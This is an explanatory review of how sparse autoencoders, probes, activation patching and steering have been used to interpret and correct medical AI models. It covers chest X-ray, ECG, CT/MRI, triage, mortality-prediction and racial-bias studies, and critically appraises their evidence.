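Different claims about a model's features need different tests. Researchers compare the model's activations with images or labels to show that it represents a concept, such as a chest drain. They need to change those activations and check whether the output changes to show that the concept affects it. They need an experiment with clinicians to show that a clinician can use the finding.

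### How a sparse autoencoder works

According to the superposition hypothesis, single neurons respond to unrelated things because a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each one over many neurons, in overlapping patterns. This works because any one image contains only a few of the concepts. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate the patterns again, in these steps:

1. Run an image through the medical model and copy the activations at one layer. This gives a list of numbers, x.
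2. Pass x through an encoder, which calculates a strength for every feature in a much longer list and replaces negative values with zero.
3. Keep the features whose strength is above zero. After training, there are only a few for each image.
4. Pass these through a decoder, which multiplies each feature's strength by that feature's direction and adds the results. This gives a reconstruction of the original activations, x̂.
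5. Calculate a loss that combines the reconstruction error with a penalty on the total strength of the features, and adjust the encoder and decoder to reduce it.

*SCALE* (2026), a study of cancer tissue images, uses this standard form to turn 1,536 activations into 12,288 features:

- Encoder: z = ReLU(W₁x + b₁)
- Decoder: x̂ = W₂z + b₂
- Loss: ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁, averaged over the images

Here z is the list of feature strengths, and training determines the weights W₁ and W₂ and the constants b₁ and b₂. The loss is the sum of the squared errors plus λ times the sum of the feature strengths, where the researchers choose λ. A larger λ gives fewer active features and a worse reconstruction.

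Suppose a layer has only two activations, x = (3, 4), and the autoencoder has three features. The values below are made up, and the decoder's constants are zero.

| Feature | Direction | Encoder weights | Encoder constant | Result | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | (1, −1) | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| B | (0, 1) | (−1, 1) | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| C | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.6, 0.8) | −0.2 | 4.8 | 4.8 |

Only C is active, so the reconstruction is 4.8 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.88, 3.84). The squared error is 0.12² + 0.16² = 0.04. If λ is 0.1, the penalty is 0.48 and the loss is 0.52. The autoencoder could reproduce x perfectly with A at 3 and B at 4, but the penalty alone would then be 0.7. Training therefore favours using C alone, despite the small error.

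The penalty also makes the estimated feature strengths too low. The reconstruction would be perfect with C at 5, but the loss is lowest with C at 4.95. In *An X-Ray Is Worth 15 Features*, Abdulaal, Fry and colleagues (2024) reduced this effect by having one part of the encoder decide which features are active and another estimate their strengths. Other designs drop the penalty and keep a fixed number of the strongest features.

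Researchers choose the layer, the length of the feature list and the degree of sparsity. The number of features they find therefore depends on these choices as well as on the medical model.

### How features get their names

The autoencoder produces numbered features without names. To name one, researchers collect the images that activate it most and look for what those images share. Because there are thousands of features, they usually use a language model to do this.

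For each feature, Abdulaal and colleagues took the ten X-rays that activated it most and gave the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet the radiologists' reports on them, but not the images. They told it to write one precise description and avoid joining alternatives with "or". In their published example, Claude found an enlarged heart in seven of the ten reports and an abnormal aorta in five, while two reports mentioned neither. It labeled the feature as an enlarged heart together with an abnormal aorta, although at least half the reports did not describe both. The feature may respond only to the heart, and the abnormal aorta may appear in the reports because older patients often have both problems.

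Names can also come from reporting habits. Another of the team's example names is "the absence of pneumothorax". Radiologists routinely write that they see no pneumothorax, so ten reports could share that phrase whatever the feature responds to. Radiologists also leave out details they have no reason to mention, such as the make of the X-ray machine. A feature that responded to one hospital's machine might therefore be named after a disease that was common there, which would hide the shortcut.

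Doctors could name the features instead, but they may disagree, as Metzger, Patil and colleagues (2026) point out in *Application of Sparse Autoencoders to Enhance Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models in Medicine*. Given a feature that responds to chest pain, an ECG term and a blood marker of heart damage, one doctor might call it "myocardial infarction" and another might call it "unstable angina", which is a different diagnosis.

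To check a feature's name with a detection test, researchers give a language model the name and some new examples and ask it to predict which ones activate the feature. If the name is accurate, the predictions should be much better than chance. But researchers often take the positive examples from the strongest activations, as Bouzid, Bannur and colleagues (2025) did in *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders*. A name can therefore pass the test and still be wrong about the images that activate the feature weakly.

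### Probes and activation patching

Researchers use probes to look for concepts they have already chosen. If the concept is a measurement, the probe is a regression instead of a classifier. *CADENCE* (2026) lists probes and saliency maps among the main tools in earlier work on ECG models. In *ECG-InterpBench*, Duan (2026) tried to predict 49 properties of each recording, such as heart rate, from the activations of six such models. Probes that combined all 768 activations at a layer reached average correlations of 0.65 to 0.77 with the true values, while the best single activation reached only 0.30 to 0.42. The models therefore contained the information but had spread it across many neurons.

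Activation patching tests whether a model uses the information that a probe finds. Suppose two X-rays differ only in that one shows a chest drain. A developer runs both through the model and saves the activations. They then run the X-ray without the drain again, with one component's activations replaced by those saved from the other X-ray. If the pneumothorax score rises, that component carries information about the drain that affects the score. Repeating this for other components shows where the effect arises. A negative result is less informative, because other components may carry the same information or compensate for the change.

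The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) counts an analysis as mechanistic only if it examines a model's internals and tests cause and effect by intervening on them. By this standard, a list of named features is a set of hypotheses. *SCALE* similarly treats each of its features as a "candidate" concept.

### What the models represent

The most thorough search of a medical model's features so far is probably the study of MAIRA-2 by Bouzid and colleagues at Microsoft Research. MAIRA-2 drafts the findings section of chest X-ray reports. It feeds the X-ray, any earlier X-ray and report, and the reason for the scan into a language model with seven billion weights. The team recorded activations at the language model's middle layer for 158,555 examples from MIMIC-CXR, a public collection of X-rays and reports. On these activations they trained an autoencoder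 with 16,384 features, about 256 of which were active at a time. They then used OpenAI's GPT-4o to name nearly all the features from 50 examples each, and tested each name on 200 others.

The team scored each feature's name by F1, which combines the share of the feature's activations that were correctly predicted from the name with the share of those predictions that were right. Only 288 features (1.8%) scored above 0.75, while 7,500 (46%) scored below 0.5, which the team treats as no better than chance. The best names included chest tube placement or removal, surgical clips, and a raised hemidiaphragm (half of the muscle under the lungs), and one high-scoring feature responded to the word "however".

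Many of the poor names were generic. The language model described 17 different features as a comparison of current and earlier images, a description that fits much of what MAIRA-2 writes. Some of the best-named features were duplicates, with two for a raised hemidiaphragm and two for atelectasis. The autoencoder may have split one concept between several features.

The features that were not rated interpretable may still be meaningful. The team gave GPT-4o only text because they doubted it could read X-rays, so it could not recognise purely visual patterns. They also found that they had accidentally reversed a setting in the autoencoder, which seems to have made its features slightly less interpretable. It is also hard to know whether 1.8% is unusually low, because most earlier studies reported results only for selected features.

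Several of MAIRA-2's features concern chest tubes, and the name of one links removing a tube with checking for pneumothorax (a collapsed lung). One would expect this from a model trained on hospital reports, since doctors often take an X-ray after removing a chest tube to see whether the lung has collapsed again. It does not show that the model infers a collapsed lung from seeing a tube. Because the names came from text, a feature might respond to the words "chest tube" in a report rather than to a tube in the image.

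The drain appears again in MedCLIP, the model Pedersen and colleagues probed. In *MedSAE*, Renzulli, Lepoutre and colleagues (2025) trained an autoencoder on MedCLIP's activations for X-rays from the CheXpert collection, expanding 512 numbers into 8,192 features. They used MedGemma, which can read images, both to name the features and to test the names. It named one feature severe right-sided pneumothorax with air under the skin and "multiple lines/tubes in place". Using that name, MedGemma predicted which X-rays would activate the feature with 73% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. But the name combines the disease with its treatment, so this result doesn't show whether the feature responds to the escaped air, the tubes or both. To find out, someone would have to test the feature on untreated patients and on patients who have tubes for other reasons.

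Renzulli and colleagues found 21 distinct names with an accuracy of about 70% or more for the autoencoder's features, compared with two for MedCLIP's original activations. However, the autoencoder had 16 times as many features as MedCLIP had activations, so it produced no more of these names per feature than MedCLIP did per activation, even excluding the 30% of features that were never active.

The team also measured how specific each feature was to one diagnostic label. They calculated the entropy of the feature's correlations with all the labels, which is lower when the correlations are concentrated on a few labels. Average entropy fell from 2.38 for the original activations to 2.25 for the autoencoder's features. This is equivalent to going from an even spread over 5.2 labels to one over 4.8, so the typical feature was still far from specific to one disease.

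*Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* (Wesp, Holland and colleagues, 2026) compared the medical model BiomedParse with DINOv3, a general-purpose image model, using 909,873 image slices from 1,844 CT and MRI scans. The autoencoders reproduced up to 94.1% of the variation in BiomedParse's activations and up to 84.1% in DINOv3's.

They then tested how well a few features could identify anatomy in the scans. With the full set of activations, the AUC was 0.907 for BiomedParse and 0.912 for DINOv3. With only ten features, the AUC fell to about 0.80 and 0.75, or 87.8% and 82.4% of the full figures. Those percentages understate the loss, because random guessing already gives an AUC of 0.5. The ten features still kept roughly 73% and 61% of the improvement over guessing.

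Wesp and colleagues included a control that the other imaging studies lacked, training autoencoders on a version of BiomedParse with random weights. The reconstructions reproduced up to 91.5% of the variation, nearly as much as for the trained model, but the AUC for identifying anatomy was at most 0.651. An accurate reconstruction is therefore poor evidence that the features mean anything. Adebayo and colleagues ran a similar test on saliency maps, scrambling a network's weights to see whether the maps changed.

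A language model that can read images checked the names by choosing the best of five descriptions for each feature, one real and four from other features. It chose the real one for 141 of 250 BiomedParse features and 170 of 250 DINOv3 features, where guessing would give about 50. These were the 250 most specific features in each model, so the result is a best case. The names covered the type of scan, the viewing plane, anatomy and patient characteristics. The scans showed only normal anatomy, so the study provides no evidence about how either model represents disease.

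Duan's ECG study is less encouraging about the autoencoders themselves. It covers 450 of them, trained at different layers and sizes on six models. In a comparison using autoencoders with 6,144 features, the correlation between each property of the recording and its best single feature averaged 0.27 to 0.34. That was higher than for random directions (0.19 to 0.29), but in all six models it was lower than for the best of the model's own neurons. The main reason to use an autoencoder is to separate concepts that neurons mix together, but here its features did not track clinical properties more closely than the neurons did.

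The features also depended on the autoencoder's random starting point. When Duan retrained it on the same activations from a different starting point, the best-matching features had an average similarity of only 0.29 to 0.38, where identical features would score about 1. This result comes from a second collection of 100,000 recordings. Barez and colleagues list such instability among the known problems of sparse autoencoders, along with duplicate features and features that never activate, and warn that many extracted features may be "non-causal or illusory".

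### Whether the features affect the output

Bouzid and colleagues tested this by steering MAIRA-2. They multiplied a feature's direction by ten and added it to the model's activations at every step of generating a report. Steering with a feature for pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) should make the report mention an effusion and otherwise leave it unchanged. They steered 67 features on 7,906 X-ray studies, choosing mostly features with accurate names and adding some that were often active, because those had worked better in early trials. GPT-4o compared the reports written with and without steering and scored the intended and unintended changes.

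Steering caused more unintended changes than intended ones. Even for the most successful feature, only 11.3% of reports changed as intended with no other changes. Across all features, about 35% of reports did not change noticeably. Some of those may not be failures, because steering toward an effusion, for example, adds nothing to a report that already describes one.

In one example, steering towards pleural effusion added a small effusion on the left, as intended. It also changed the description of a shadow in the left lung from possible infection to possible atelectasis, although the report still did not rule out infection. Effusion and atelectasis often occur together, so the model may have learned to report them together. Other changes had no such explanation. Steering with a feature named for the immediate notification of findings by telephone did not add a telephone call to the report,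 but added a collapsed lung and a second effusion.

Features with accurate names were not noticeably more likely to respond to steering. This matters for using the names as explanations, because the detection test measures only whether a name predicts when a feature is active. The cause may be the features, the names or the steering method, which applied the same push to every word. Steering is also difficult outside medicine. Bouzid and colleagues cite a general benchmark in which almost all steering methods did much worse than changing the instructions or retraining the model.

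Abdulaal and colleagues avoided the problem by building a report generator, SAE-Rad, from the features. They trained an autoencoder with 49,152 features on Rad-DINO, a model that turns a chest X-ray into 768 numbers. About 14 features were active for each X-ray. Claude then wrote each report from the names of the active features, so the features affected the report by design.

The team compared SAE-Rad with other systems using RadFact, a score for which a language model checks whether the sentences in a generated report agree with the radiologist's report. SAE-Rad scored 37.2, similar to the 36.9 scored by CheXagent, a model trained on 1.1 million scans. Copying the report of the most similar X-ray in the training data scored 30.0, and MAIRA-2, a conventional system, scored 50.4. The names therefore contained information about the X-rays, but MAIRA-2 wrote more accurate reports.

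Abdulaal and colleagues overstate their result when they call their system "verifiably faithful" to the image model. The autoencoder reproduced 84.3% of the variation in Rad-DINO's activations, and information in the rest could not reach the report. Misnaming a feature would put a wrong finding in the report even if the feature itself was sound. Claude could also draw on the reason for the scan and the patient's earlier reports. In a separate comparison, adding these raised the RadFact score from 32.7 to 38.5, so part of a report could describe the patient's history rather than the new X-ray.

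The team also tested two features by editing them. They trained an image generator to produce an X-ray from Rad-DINO's 768 numbers. Turning the pacemaker feature up or down made a pacemaker appear or disappear in the generated X-ray, and a similar edit changed the size of the heart. This is good evidence that the two features represent what their names describe, but it does not show how a diagnostic model that used Rad-DINO would respond to them.

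Duan's results are better on this point than on representation. Duan changed either a few autoencoder features or a few neurons until a probe's reading of one ECG property shifted by a set amount, then measured how far unrelated readings moved. The typical unintended change was 1.3 to 2.1 times the intended one with neurons and 0.7 to 1.1 times with features. Features were more precise in all five models that qualified for the comparison, but only 5 to 15 of the 49 properties qualified in each model, and the test measured probe readings rather than diagnoses.

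| Study | Does the model represent the concept? | Does the concept affect the output? | Can a clinician use the finding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouzid and colleagues, MAIRA-2 | Tested; 1.8% of features had accurate names | Tested; steering mostly caused unintended changes | Not tested |
| Abdulaal and colleagues, SAE-Rad | Tested through report accuracy and edits to two features | True by design for its own reports; not tested on a separate diagnostic model | A radiologist assessed the reports, not the features |
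| Renzulli and colleagues, MedCLIP | Tested; 21 names about 70% accurate or better | Not tested | Not tested |
| Wesp and colleagues, CT and MRI | Tested for normal anatomy | Not tested on a diagnosis | Not tested |
| Duan, ECG models | Tested; single features did worse than single neurons | Tested on probe readings only | Not tested |

### The case for using features in medicine

Only one clinician, a specialist radiologist, helped test any of these systems. The radiologist checked 165 sentences from 30 reports by SAE-Rad, CheXagent and the copying method. SAE-Rad's reports needed 7% fewer edits and had almost half the rate of clinically significant errors. The radiologist did not use the features to judge whether a report was right, so the study did not test whether the features would help someone catch an error.

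Metzger and colleagues argue for analyzing the internals of medical language models. If a model recommends an unsafe drug, they write, such an analysis might reveal whether it failed to account for an allergy in the patient's record or had learned a false association in training. The developer could then prevent similar errors. They contrast this with SHAP, which identifies important inputs but offers no way to change how the model handles them, and with written reasoning, which may be only what the model generates as the most fitting explanation. They suggest that decision support software could show clinicians the most important features behind an output.

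The paper's main example is a model that diagnoses acute heart failure. A clinician might see that features for fluid in the lungs, an enlarged heart and a blood-thinning drug were active, which would suggest heart failure without confirming it. The diagnosis would be more convincing if features for a raised blood marker and a weakly pumping heart on ultrasound were active too.

The example is hypothetical, and it shows only that the model represents these findings. MAIRA-2's steering results suggest that a feature can be active without influencing the diagnosis. A developer also wouldn't always need an autoencoder to investigate the unsafe prescription. They could remove the allergy from the record and see whether the recommendation changed. If it didn't, the model probably ignored the allergy, but the developer still wouldn't know why.

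Metzger and colleagues accept several of these limits. Sparse autoencoders, which they describe as "post hoc auditing tools rather than clinical validation tools", cannot establish that a recommendation is correct or safe. Each autoencoder covers one layer, so even several of them would not faithfully reconstruct the model's reasoning. Training one costs an estimated $1,000 to $4,000 in computing, and trying different settings can easily take the total above $10,000. A device manufacturer could afford that, but Metzger and colleagues expect that having physicians name the features will also be slow and expensive.

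### When a simpler method is enough

Barez and colleagues recommend matching the method to the question. Their survey is about AI safety in general and mainly covers language models, but most of its advice applies to medical devices. Ordinary tests of a model's outputs are fast and need few resources, and they suit monitoring and detecting faults after an update. Attribution methods such as SHAP are useful for debugging, and probes are useful for locating information inside a model.

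They consider mechanistic analysis necessary to verify how a model produces a behaviour, not only that it does so under test conditions. They also recommend it for safety guarantees that must hold beyond the tested inputs, and for showing that a model lacks a certain capability, because tests can reveal a capability but cannot prove its absence. They add that the analysis takes substantial resources and is often incomplete, and that finding a mechanism does not guarantee control over it.

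A developer who already suspects that a pneumothorax model relies on chest drains can use the simpler tests described earlier, without a sparse autoencoder. The autoencoder's features could be more useful when nobody has thought of drains, because a feature name that mentions tubes, like that of MedCLIP's pneumothorax feature, might prompt someone to run those tests.

Showing that a model has no shortcut is much harder than showing that it has one. The developer would need a nearly complete and correctly named list of the features the model represents, and the names of nearly half of MAIRA-2's features were no better than chance. Even if no feature on a list like that were named for the make of the X-ray machine, the model could still be relying on it.

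## Experiments that use mechanistic findings to correct clinical errors

Bouzid and colleagues steered MAIRA-2 to test whether its features affected its reports, not to make the reports more accurate. Other researchers have used mechanistic findings to try to correct clinical models' mistakes. Editing a trained model's activations has corrected few errors so far. Retraining a model with unwanted features removed has worked somewhat better, though simpler fixes have often done about as well.

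### Four attempts to correct missed hazards

*Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) compared four mechanistic methods on triage, the task of deciding which patients need urgent attention. It used 400 short cases, 144 of which physicians had judged to contain a hazard, such as a drug interaction or a severe allergic reaction. The models read each case and wrote a recommendation. A program counted the hazard as detected if the recommendation contained a phrase such as "call 911" or "call your doctor".

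The team tested two models with about eight billion weights each. Qwen 2.5 7B, a general-purpose language model, detected 65 of the 144 hazards (45%) and wrongly flagged 40 of the 256 harmless cases (16%). Steerling-8B passes its computation through a layer of 33,732 named concepts, which a user can turn up or down. It detected 51 hazards (35%) and wrongly flagged 78 harmless cases (30%), so it flagged harmless cases almost as often as hazards.

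The team tried these methods:

- Concept steering. For each case, they chose the 20 Steerling concepts most associated with that kind of hazard and set them to fixed values.
- Sparse autoencoder steering. They trained an autoencoder on Qwen's middle layer and found 3,695 features associated with hazards. They set the top 20 to their average strength in correctly detected hazards, or to twice that.
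- Activation patching. They calculated the average difference in Qwen's activations between detected and missed hazards, and added it at the layer where the two groups seemed to differ most.
- Probing and steering. They trained probes to separate hazards from harmless cases, and steered at the layer with the best probe. The steering direction, which they call a truthfulness separator vector, was again the average difference between detected and missed hazards.

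The last two edits are therefore very similar, and the team applied them only one layer apart.

| Method | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections lost | Random control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling: hazard concepts set to zero | 17 of 85 (20%) | 25 of 47 (53%) | 26 corrected, 29 lost |
| Steerling: hazard concepts set to a high but normal level | 19 of 85 (22%) | 24 of 47 (51%) | None reported |
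| Qwen: autoencoder features | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 | 0 corrected, 0 lost |
| Qwen: patching, strength 1 | 6 of 79 (8%) | 6 of 65 (9%) | None reported |
| Qwen: patching, strength 5 | 16 of 79 (20%) | 5 of 65 (8%) | None reported |
| Qwen: separator vector, strength 1 | 5 of 79 (6%) | 5 of 65 (8%) | 7 corrected, 7 lost |
| Qwen: separator vector, strength 10 | 19 of 79 (24%) | 4 of 65 (6%) | Not completed |

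Changing the hazard concepts in Steerling did no better than changing random ones. The best fixed setting was to switch the hazard concepts off, which should have made detection worse if the concepts worked as their names suggest.

Steering helped only in Qwen, and only at high strengths. At strength 10, the separator vector raised the number of detected hazards from 65 to 80 of 144. The team ran out of computing time for the random control at that strength, but at strength 5 a random direction corrected three missed hazards and made Qwen miss nine it had previously detected, so the vector probably had a specific effect. But the team calculated the vector from the same 144 hazards they tested it on, so it might do worse on new cases. They also do not report how steering affected the 256 harmless cases. If steering simply made Qwen recommend urgent care more often, it would correct missed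 hazards but also raise more false alarms.

### What Qwen's activations contain

Basu and colleagues compare the best probe's AUC of 0.982 with Qwen's 45% sensitivity and call the difference a 53-point gap between what the model knows and what it does. But AUC describes how well a score ranks cases, while sensitivity depends on the chosen threshold, so accuracy gives a fairer comparison. The probe classified about 96% of the 400 cases correctly, while Qwen's own answers were right in 281 cases, or 70%. Even if all 15 of the probe's mistakes were missed hazards, it would have detected 129 of the 144 hazards, or 90%.

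Part of this gap arose because the scoring program missed recommendations in the third person, such as "contact the patient's healthcare provider". With a refined program, Qwen's sensitivity rose from 45% to 73%, and the number of missed hazards fell from 79 to 39. The team argues that the flaw does not bias the steering results because it affects answers equally with and without steering. But they had also used the original program to label hazards "detected" or "missed" before calculating the separator vector. The vector may therefore partly represent a way of phrasing advice, and some of the 19 corrections may be changes of wording.

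The gap that remains after the better scoring may not be between knowledge and action, although the team writes that the model "knows that it knows" yet fails to act. The probe learned from physicians' labels, so its success does not show that Qwen itself had identified the hazards. The probe's AUC was already 0.964 at the first layer, before most of the model's processing, so much of the information probably comes directly from the words in the message. The team could have tested this with a classifier trained on word counts, but does not report one.

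The probe could also have used a shortcut. Physicians wrote 132 of the 144 hazard cases, while 188 of the 256 harmless cases were real messages from Medicaid, the American public insurance programme for people on low incomes. Suppose a classifier knew no medicine and simply gave every physician-written case a higher score than every real message. Its AUC is the share of hazard–harmless pairs that it ranks correctly, with ties counting as half:

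| Hazard case | Harmless case | Number of pairs | Ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician-written | Real | 132 × 188 = 24,816 | 24,816 |
| Physician-written | Physician-written | 132 × 68 = 8,976 | 4,488 (ties) |
| Real | Real | 12 × 188 = 2,256 | 1,128 (ties) |
| Real | Physician-written | 12 × 68 = 816 | 0 |
| Total | | 36,864 | 30,432 |

The AUC would be 30,432 / 36,864, or about 0.83, without any information about the hazards themselves.

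The appendix does not give the probe's results within each source, but the overall AUC of 0.982 sets rough limits on them. At that AUC, the probe ranked about 664 pairs wrongly. If all of these were pairs of physician-written cases, the AUC within that source would still be about 0.93, so the probe must have detected more than the source. But if all were pairs of real messages, the AUC within that source would be only 0.71. A working triage system would have to read real messages, and the study included only 12 that contained a hazard.

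### Why editing the activations did so little

The autoencoder result is weak evidence against autoencoders in general. The team trained theirs on 62,662 tokens (words or parts of words) from 400 cases. On average, 1,455 of its 16,384 features were active for each token, compared with about 256 of 16,384 in the autoencoder for MAIRA-2. With so many features active, each one is less likely to represent a distinct concept. Many of the 3,695 "hazard" features may also respond to the style of the physician-written cases.

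Basu and colleagues suggest that later layers compensated for the edits. But the edits did not change any output at all, even with random features or at double strength. This could also mean that the edits were too small or that the code did not apply them properly. The team reports no positive control, meaning a test of the same procedure on an output it is known to change.

A second triage study used better autoencoders, which other groups had trained and released. Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, gave 60 cases to two Gemma 3 models and Qwen3-8B. All the cases came from one benchmark, so probes could not use differences between sources. Probes applied to activations recorded while the models read each case classified whether emergency care was an acceptable answer, with an AUC of 0.95 to 1.00. At the last token before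 the answer, the AUC fell to 0.80 to 0.88 in the Gemma models and close to 0.5, or chance, in Qwen3.

This suggests another possible reason for the earlier failure. Basu's probe used activations averaged over the whole message, but the patching and separator vector changed activations only at the last token. Information that is easy to find while the model processes a case may be much weaker where it begins its answer, so a successful probe does not show where to intervene.

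Fraile Navarro's team also edited features in the smaller Gemma model, which changed at most two of its 60 answers. These features were related to the answer format rather than urgency, so the edits were not a direct attempt to correct triage errors. Switching the format itself from multiple choice to free text had a much larger effect, raising the small model's accuracy from 55.0% to 71.7%. But the same switch lowered the larger Gemma model's accuracy from 81.7% to 71.7%, so a manufacturer would have to test this fix on each model.

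*Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (Liu, 2026) is a stronger test of steering, using 1,273 medical exam questions. Llama-3.1-8B sometimes gave a wrong answer after long reasoning even though it answered the same question correctly in at least six of ten attempts. A probe could detect these failures with 71.6% accuracy, only modestly better than the 66.7% achieved by always guessing the more common class.

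Liu tried 29 ways of steering the model away from such failures, and none reliably improved its accuracy. The same code did change how often the model refused requests, so a programming error alone does not explain the lack of improvement. The direction associated with the failures overlapped heavily with activity the model seemed to need to answer correctly. Removing that direction lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points, while removing random directions had almost no effect.

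| Method | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Steering with a direction specific to the type of failure | −0.2 |
| Steering with a direction shared by all types of failure | −12.1 |
| Best of ten changes to the prompt | +0.6 |
| Asking the model to criticise and revise its answer | −5.9 |
| A small network trained to edit the activations | +2.8 |
| Taking the majority answer from ten attempts | +7.4 |

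The trained network corrected 140 wrong answers and made 104 correct ones wrong. Majority voting worked best and needed no access to the activations, but it took ten times as much computing.

Liu also used a probe to decide when the model should decline to answer. When the model answered only the 60% of questions on which the probe was most confident, its accuracy rose by 5.5 points to 72.3%. Basu's team proposes using a probe as a separate monitor that refers doubtful cases to a person. This would use what the probe detects without changing the model's behaviour, but the monitor would need testing on real messages from other hospitals.

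### Retraining without formatting features

Developers can also use features to change what a model learns during training. Mu and Chen (2026) did this in *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable* with Concept-guided Artifact Suppression Tuning (CAST). The method is meant to stop models from predicting death based on the layout of hospital notes, such as line breaks, list markers and the placeholders that replace patients' names. These details can reflect how a hospital writes its notes rather than how ill the patient is.

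They used 49,832 discharge notes from intensive care patients. About 1,830 of the notes were followed by a death within 30 days of leaving hospital. CAST works in these steps:

1. Train an autoencoder on one layer of a medical text model. Mu and Chen used about 410 million tokens, over 6,000 times as many as Basu's team, and allowed 64 active features per token.
2. Have a language model describe each feature three times, from the ten passages that activate it most.
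3. Select a feature for removal only if all three answers call it an artefact of formatting or anonymisation and unrelated to mortality.
4. Subtract the selected features from the activations and train the later layers to predict death from what remains.

For each token, the new activation vector is h′ = h − Σⱼ zⱼdⱼ, where h is the original vector, and zⱼ and dⱼ are the strength and direction of unwanted feature j. Subtracting the features, instead of replacing the activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction, preserves information that the autoencoder failed to capture.

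Mu and Chen compared CAST with ordinary training and with removing the notes' formatting beforehand. The table shows one layer from each of their two text models, with the autoencoder type that gave the higher F1 at that layer. F1 measures how well the model's alarms match the deaths. Calibration error is the average gap between predicted and actual risk, so lower is better.

| Model and method | F1, threshold of 0.5 | F1, tuned threshold | AUC | Calibration error |
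|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClinicalBERT, ordinary training | 0.260 | 0.294 | 0.832 | 0.225 |
| ClinicalBERT, formatting deleted | 0.247 | 0.300 | 0.855 | 0.295 |
| ClinicalBERT, CAST | 0.296 | 0.300 | 0.858 | 0.215 |
| Clinical-Longformer, ordinary training | 0.203 | 0.279 | 0.856 | 0.329 |
| Clinical-Longformer, formatting deleted | 0.304 | 0.284 | 0.837 | 0.313 |
| Clinical-Longformer, CAST | 0.323 | 0.307 | 0.853 | 0.222 |

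CAST significantly improved calibration in seven of the eight comparisons with ordinary training, and AUC in four. It never significantly improved F1 once each model had a suitable threshold. Much of the gain at the fixed threshold therefore seems to come from more realistic risk scores rather than better separation of patients who died from those who survived. The calibration errors are still large, given that fewer than 4% of patients died. The training gave extra weight to the rare deaths, which tends to inflate predicted risks. Recalibrating the scores afterwards could probably correct much of this inflation, but Mu and Chen do not compare CAST with that simpler fix.

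A control experiment gives better evidence that the choice of features matters. Removing formatting features from ClinicalBERT improved its performance, but removing the same number of mortality-related features harmed it. Deleting the formatting from the text sometimes worked about as well as CAST, but less consistently.

No clinician checked the feature labels. In the ClinicalBERT autoencoder used in the table, the language model classified 79% of features as related to mortality, which suggests that it applied the label loosely. Mu and Chen trained each model from only one random starting point, and all the notes came from one hospital. They repeated the evaluation on older notes from that hospital, but do not present this as a test of CAST in a new setting. The study therefore does not show whether removing formatting features helps a model at a new hospital, which would be the main reason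 to remove them.

### Finding and reducing racial bias

In *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, Ahsan and Wallace (2025) looked for features related to race in two Gemma 2 models. They trained a probe on autoencoder features to predict from a hospital discharge summary whether the patient was Black or white, although only 4.3% of the summaries stated the patient's race. In both models, the most predictive feature responded to mentions of Black patients, as well as to gunshot wounds, incarceration and altercations with the police. It also responded to cocaine use.

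They then strengthened this feature while the models judged whether 500 patients might become belligerent. The share of "yes" answers rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger one. Strengthening a feature for white patients changed that share by −1 and +9 points, respectively. None of the models' written reasons mentioned race, so a clinician reading them would not have discovered the effect. But the feature also responded to violence, so strengthening it may have suggested violence directly as well as changing the patient's apparent race.

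Removing the feature worked well in a simple task, in which the researchers asked the models to invent patients with a given condition and counted how many were Black.

| Condition | Before | With an anti-bias prompt | With the feature removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cocaine abuse | 88% | 64% | 46% |
| High blood pressure in pregnancy | 85% | 71% | 52% |
| Uterine fibroids | 99% | 84% | 73% |

The original figures were clearly exaggerated, but a lower figure is not always more accurate, because some of these conditions are more common in Black patients.

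The result did not carry over to more realistic tasks. The models read notes about real patients and judged whether each had a particular condition, or read scenarios and decided whether to give pain relief. The researchers changed only the patient's stated race and measured how much this shifted the model's preference for "yes" over "no". Race affected the answers in all five combinations of task and model. Removing several race-related features had no effect in three of them and reduced the shift only slightly in the other two, from 0.51 to about 0.46 for fibroids and from 0.18 to about 0.15 for high blood pressure. Telling the model not to make assumptions based on race significantly reduced the shift in four of the five. In the fifth, on cocaine abuse, the prompt overcorrected and made the model more likely to answer "yes" for white patients.

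Ahsan and Wallace suggest that information about race is mixed with medical concepts in realistic notes, so removing a few features leaves much of it in place. An earlier paper, *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare* (Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2025), supports this. It found that models stored information about gender in a few middle layers, where patching could reliably change it, while information about race was more spread out.

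A developer could have found the bias in the realistic tasks without an autoencoder, by changing the stated race and comparing the answers. The autoencoder revealed specific associations, such as the one with cocaine, that the developer might not have thought to test. It was more useful for finding the bias than for reducing it.

### Larger models and other uses of the findings

The error rates in these experiments are weak evidence about how often the best current systems err. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026), Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues gave 60 triage cases to six leading models of early 2026, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Overall accuracy ranged from 79% to 84%, depending on the format. Qwen's 45% sensitivity was measured on a different task, so the figures are not directly comparable, but a much more capable model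 would make fewer errors to correct.

Large models can also fail to use information they appear to have. *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026) reports that models tested on cancer cases named the correct next step in their reasoning but did not choose it in 3.1% to 9.1% of items. This finding does not show whether steering would help, because it concerns written reasoning rather than information found by a probe. The experiments on models of eight or nine billion weights remain relevant to manufacturers that use small models, for example to keep patient data on a hospital's own computers.

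*Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) counts interpretability research as actionable if it leads people to make decisions they would not otherwise have made, for a purpose beyond interpretability itself. Steering the model is only one way to act on a finding. A developer might also correct the training data, retrain the model or decide not to release it, and a clinician might decide not to rely on an output. By this definition, finding a feature that links Black patients with cocaine could be useful even if removing it does not fix the model, as long as someone acts on the finding and checks that the action helped.

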